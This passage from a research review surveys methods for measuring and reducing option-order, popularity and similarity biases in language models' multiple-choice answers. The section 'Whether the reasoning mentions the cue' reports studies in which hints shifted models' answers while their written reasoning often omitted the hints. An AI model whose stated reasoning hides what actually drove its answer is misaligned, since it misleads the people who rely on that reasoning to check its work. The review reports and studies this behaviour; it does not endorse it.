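The error here is measured from the model's own average, not from the truth. Averaged over the seven models, the Williams design was right only 0.69 points more often than rotations, which missed the significance threshold Yuan and Yuan had set in advance. Their test of whether the circular effects explain the advantage also failed. Most of the accuracy gain comes from averaging itself, which added about five to nine points for the models in the table. But when the number of options is even, the Williams design needs no more runs than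 rotations, so there is little reason not to use it. An odd number of options requires twice as many runs for the same balance.

The choice of orders also affects measurement. An experimenter who compares only rotations measures the total variation between orders minus the error that remains after averaging over rotations. In these models, this left out 5 to 14% of the variance.

**Reusing computation across orders.** To repeat a question with its options in different orders, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, store the model's internal results for the question and reuse them, so the model processes only the options for each new order. If the question and the set of options have 50 tokens each, 24 orders require processing 50 + 24 × 50 = 1,250 tokens instead of 2,400. The largest reduction they report is 54.4%.

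### Stable answers can still be wrong

The order of the options cannot affect a model that never sees them. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested this idea among several others on four small models. In one method, the model writes a free answer without the options, and a program picks the option with the most similar wording or vector. In another, the same model does the matching in a second call. A third shows the model one option at a time and asks for a score from 0 to 100. These are the accuracies on 1,140 MMLU questions, in per cent:

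| Method | Calls | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 59.1 | 74.3 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| Majority vote over rotations | 4 | 61.9 | 75.2 | 82.1 | 85.4 |
| Free answer, program matches | 1 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 44.7 |
| Free answer, model matches | 2 | 59.4 | 68.5 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Each option scored alone | 4 | 55.9 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 85.9 |
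| Reasoning first | 1 | 65.6 | 75.3 | 89.1 | 86.8 |
| Reasoning first, vote over rotations | 4 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 88.9 | 90.3 |

Using a program to match free answers to the options gave a flip rate of zero, but fewer than half the answers were right. The free answers often used different words from the options, and the program could not match them. Scoring each option alone is also unaffected by option order, but it helped two models and hurt the other two. A model cannot judge "all of the above" without seeing the other options, and for about a fifth of the questions put to Qwen and Llama, the result depended on how the program broke ties.

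A remedy can also make answers steadier without changing accuracy. When GPT-4.1 mini answered freely and then matched its answers to the options, its flip rate fell from 20.3% to 12.6% with no significant change in accuracy. Reasoning barely changed Llama's flip rate (54.7% and 53.3%), but the flips no longer favoured one position, and the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points.

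Hanna and Feng tried only one set of prompts per method, and some of the flips may be ordinary variation in the hosted models, so it is safest not to judge a remedy by its flip rate alone.

### More runs or more exact numbers

People who run a model on their own computer often store its parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes each number less exact. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on exact parameters or on more orders. They counted the cost as the amount of parameter data the computer reads. For *K* orders and *b* bits per parameter, compared with one run at 16 bits, it is

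$$\text{cost} = K \times \frac{b + 0.25}{16}$$

The extra quarter of a bit pays for a scaling factor shared by each group of 64 parameters. They tested the two smallest Qwen3 models on 1,200 questions, averaging over rotations:

| Bits | Orders | Cost | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
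| 6 | 4 | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.27 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.81 | 26.0% | 28.0% |

Reducing precision to 6 bits did not lower accuracy, so the best plan was to use 6 bits and put the remaining compute into running each question with up to four answer orders. Below 6 bits, higher precision helped more than extra runs. At 4 bits, the smaller model chose option A 78% of the time. Averaging over four orders cancelled this preference and recovered 12.7 points, but two orders at 6 bits were still more accurate and took less compute. At 3 bits, there was almost nothing left for averaging to recover.

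The rule may not hold for other models. Khan and colleagues used the simplest way of rounding, and better methods lose less at 3 and 4 bits. Their formula for resource use also assumes that the computer reads the parameters again for every order. If it processes all four orders together, it reads the parameters only once, and the extra orders add almost nothing by this measure.

### Reshuffling in training, and options that cannot see each other

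Averaging has to be paid for with every question, whereas training is a single expense. The obvious method is to show the model each training question several times with the options reshuffled. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that returns a probability for each option without writing anything. They measured the accuracy drop, which is average accuracy minus the share of questions the model gets right in every order they tried:

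| Method | Average accuracy, seven tests | Accuracy drop | Average accuracy, three unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 59.5% |
| Two passes, reshuffled | 68.6% | 9.8 | 58.7% |
| Four passes, reshuffled | 67.7% | 9.5 | 57.1% |
| Four passes, same order | 67.1% | 14.2 | 56.9% |
| Standard training, average of eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 60.5% |
| Options hidden from each other | 67.9% | 0.0 | 59.0% |

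Reshuffling appears to give almost no benefit over standard training, but it does better than four passes in the same order, with a drop of 9.5 points instead of 14.2. Repeating the same questions seems to make a model fit them too closely, which increases the drop, and reshuffling mostly offsets that increase. Reshuffling also had no crude position preference to correct, because the right answers in the training data were already spread evenly across all positions.

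Tree attention, the method in the last row, changes which parts of the text each token can draw on. Normally each token can draw on everything before it, so the model processes the fourth option using the first three. In tree attention, every option draws on the question but not on the other options, and the model treats all options as starting at the same position. A final token then draws on all the options to compare them. Their order cannot affect the result, and the model needs only one run. Each training step took about 1.2 times as long. Liu and colleagues also applied tree attention to the standard model after it had been trained, which lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. They did not test chat models that write out their reasoning.

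Their results also support the case against rotations. On questions with ten options, averaging ten rotations left a drop of 8.7 points, while averaging eight random orders left a drop of 7.8 points.

### Rewarding the same answer in every order

Reshuffling never tells the model that two versions are the same question. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, built that into reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. The standard method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. The new version compares answers across orders:

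1. The program writes each four-option question in five orders, the four rotations and one reversed order, and the model answers each of them several times.
2. It translates every letter back into the option it stood for.
3. An answer gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus small rewards or penalties for format and length.
4. It gets a further +1 if it names the option that is most common over all five orders, and −1 if it does not or if there is a tie.
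5. The program compares each total reward *r* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all the orders together, and makes answers with a positive advantage more probable:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model gives one answer per order, "Ottawa" three times and "Toronto" twice. If we leave out format and length, the reward is 1 + 1 = 2 for each "Ottawa" and −1 − 1 = −2 for each "Toronto". The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 1.96, so the advantage is +0.82 for each "Ottawa" and −1.22 for each "Toronto".

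Now suppose Toronto is the more common answer. Each "Toronto" earns −1 + 1 = 0 and each "Ottawa" earns 1 − 1 = 0. All rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing about which city is the capital. At this weight, the reward for agreement cancels the reward for being right whenever the most common answer is wrong and the others are right. Doubling the weight on agreement would train the model towards Toronto. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues doubled it, accuracy fell slightly on all seven of their tests.

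The main comparison in the paper sets the trained model, reasoning before it answers, against the original model answering directly. A separate table for Llama 3.1 8B allows a fairer one. Consistency is the share of all 24 orders that give the most common answer, which would be roughly 35% for random guesses:

| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge, accuracy | Consistency | GPQA, accuracy | Consistency |
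|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, direct | 54.2% | 68.9% | 27.3% | 40.0% |
| Original, reasoning | 62.4% | 74.3% | 24.5% | 53.9% |
| Trained, direct | 66.5% | 77.9% | 31.0% | 54.1% |
| Trained, reasoning | 67.9% | 81.9% | 32.1% | 57.2% |

Training helped in both modes, but much of the gain came from reinforcement learning alone. Ordinary GRPO raised the general-knowledge score to 67.3% and consistency to 77.9%, and comparing across orders added another 0.6 and 4.0 points, respectively. On GPQA, the comparison added 9.2 points of consistency for Qwen3 8B but only 0.8 for Qwen3 32B.

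The trained model remains sensitive to order. On a test of judging which of two responses was better, its judgment stayed the same in 79.0% of cases when only the labels changed and in 45.5% when only the order changed.

Guda and colleagues train models to give stable answers without using the correct answers. Their method penalises a model when an option's probability changes with the order of the options. A model could avoid the penalty by giving every option the same probability, so a second term rewards confidence. Their measure of variation fell by 58% on average, and the standard deviation of accuracy by 27%. The objective does not favour the right answer over a wrong one that the model gives in every order.

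### What reasoning can do

Reasoning before answering can reduce the effects of all three cues, because the model writes its final answer after text that contains relevant facts. Lehmann and colleagues found that reasoning made the effects of order, popularity and co-occurrence negligible in the two larger Qwen3 models. Li and colleagues found that position had almost no effect on the answers of reasoning models.

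The benefit of reasoning depends on the model having something useful to write down. In Hanna and Feng's test, reasoning raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered its flip rate by 7.2 points, but did little for Qwen2.5 7B. In the GPQA column above, reasoning made the original Llama much more consistent on hard science questions, but its accuracy fell from 27.3% to 24.5%, about what guessing would give.

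Telling a model to be careful seems to do little. Abdallah and colleagues tried step-by-step prompts and explicit warnings about popularity on questions where every wrong option was more famous than the right one, and accuracy rose by 0 to 4 points. This is weak evidence against such prompts, because famous wrong options had not lowered the average accuracy of the open models they tested.

### Whether the reasoning mentions the cue

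Readers may not be able to spot a biased answer from a model's written reasoning, because the reasoning often leaves out the cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier studies that raised this doubt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the positions of the example answers. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention these features. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

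Young repeated that design with 12 open reasoning models, which had between 7 and 685 billion parameters where the size was public. Each model answered 498 questions, and hints influenced 10,276 answers in total. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these answers for Seed 1.6 Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, the highest. The rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. It also varied with the type of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

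A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. The rates are rough, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

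All of these hints point to a particular answer, and a model can quote them. The rates do not carry over to fame and mention order, because there the prompt contains no sentence like "choose France" to quote. Arcuschin and colleagues collected contradictory answers, each with its own plausible argument. These answers suggest that reasoning can also hide a bias that nobody introduced on purpose.

### Remedies for fame and similarity

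Abdallah and colleagues designed a correction for popularity, PopDebias, which reduces the probability of famous options. From features such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its choice, it estimates how strongly fame has misled the model. It learns to make this estimate, *b*, from a small set of questions with known answers. It then multiplies the probability of each option by a weight that depends on its page-view popularity *m*:

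$$w_i = 1 - b\,\frac{m_i}{m_{\max}}$$

When asked about Henry IV's second wife, DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave the famous Marguerite of Valois a probability of 0.276. If it gave Marie de' Medici, whose popularity score is 0.356, a probability of 0.26, and *b* were 0.5, Marguerite's weight would be 0.5 and Marie's 0.82. Multiplying each probability by its weight would give 0.138 for Marguerite and 0.214 for Marie, so Marie would become the answer.

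On the questions where the right answer was always the least famous option, Llama 3 8B rose from 45.5% to 67.0% on one set, and Falcon 7B rose from 26.5% to 76.2% on average over four. But a program that always picks the least famous option would score 100% on these questions without reading them. Falcon also began close to chance, so most of its gain can't come from uncovering hidden knowledge.

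PopDebias does more than favour less famous options, since it gained 2.2 points on average over eight models even when the right answer was the most famous option. But it learns from labelled examples, and if those come from the same version of the test, they contain information a user with a new question would not have, namely whether the right answers tend to be famous or obscure. A proper test would use a set balanced between famous and obscure right answers. The correction also needs the probability of every option, which most commercial models do not provide.

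Chan and colleagues addressed the popularity cue in the training text itself by evening out how often countries appeared, but only for very small models.

The closest remedies for similarity correct for associations between an answer and the question's wording. A sentence such as "___ was born in" makes some places likely answers even when no person is named. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) records the model's internal response to the sentence without a subject and uses it to correct the response to the full question. This improved fact retrieval in models up to Llama 2 and lowered benchmark scores that the wording had inflated. *UniArk* (2024) corrects for both the wording and answers that are likely in general. In older models that fill in blanks, making both corrections together gave the largest gains.

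Neither method targets the association between a candidate and the subject, such as the one between Toronto and Canada that can lead a model to name Toronto as the capital. Besides the referencing text described earlier, Zhang and colleagues propose a training method that comes closer to doing so. It makes a model forget the co-occurrences it has just learned, and this helped the model learn the facts themselves from plain narrative text. The method applies to facts that a researcher is teaching a model, not to associations left over from pretraining. None of these three studies directly tests whether the treated model also chooses closely associated wrong candidates less often in comparison questions.
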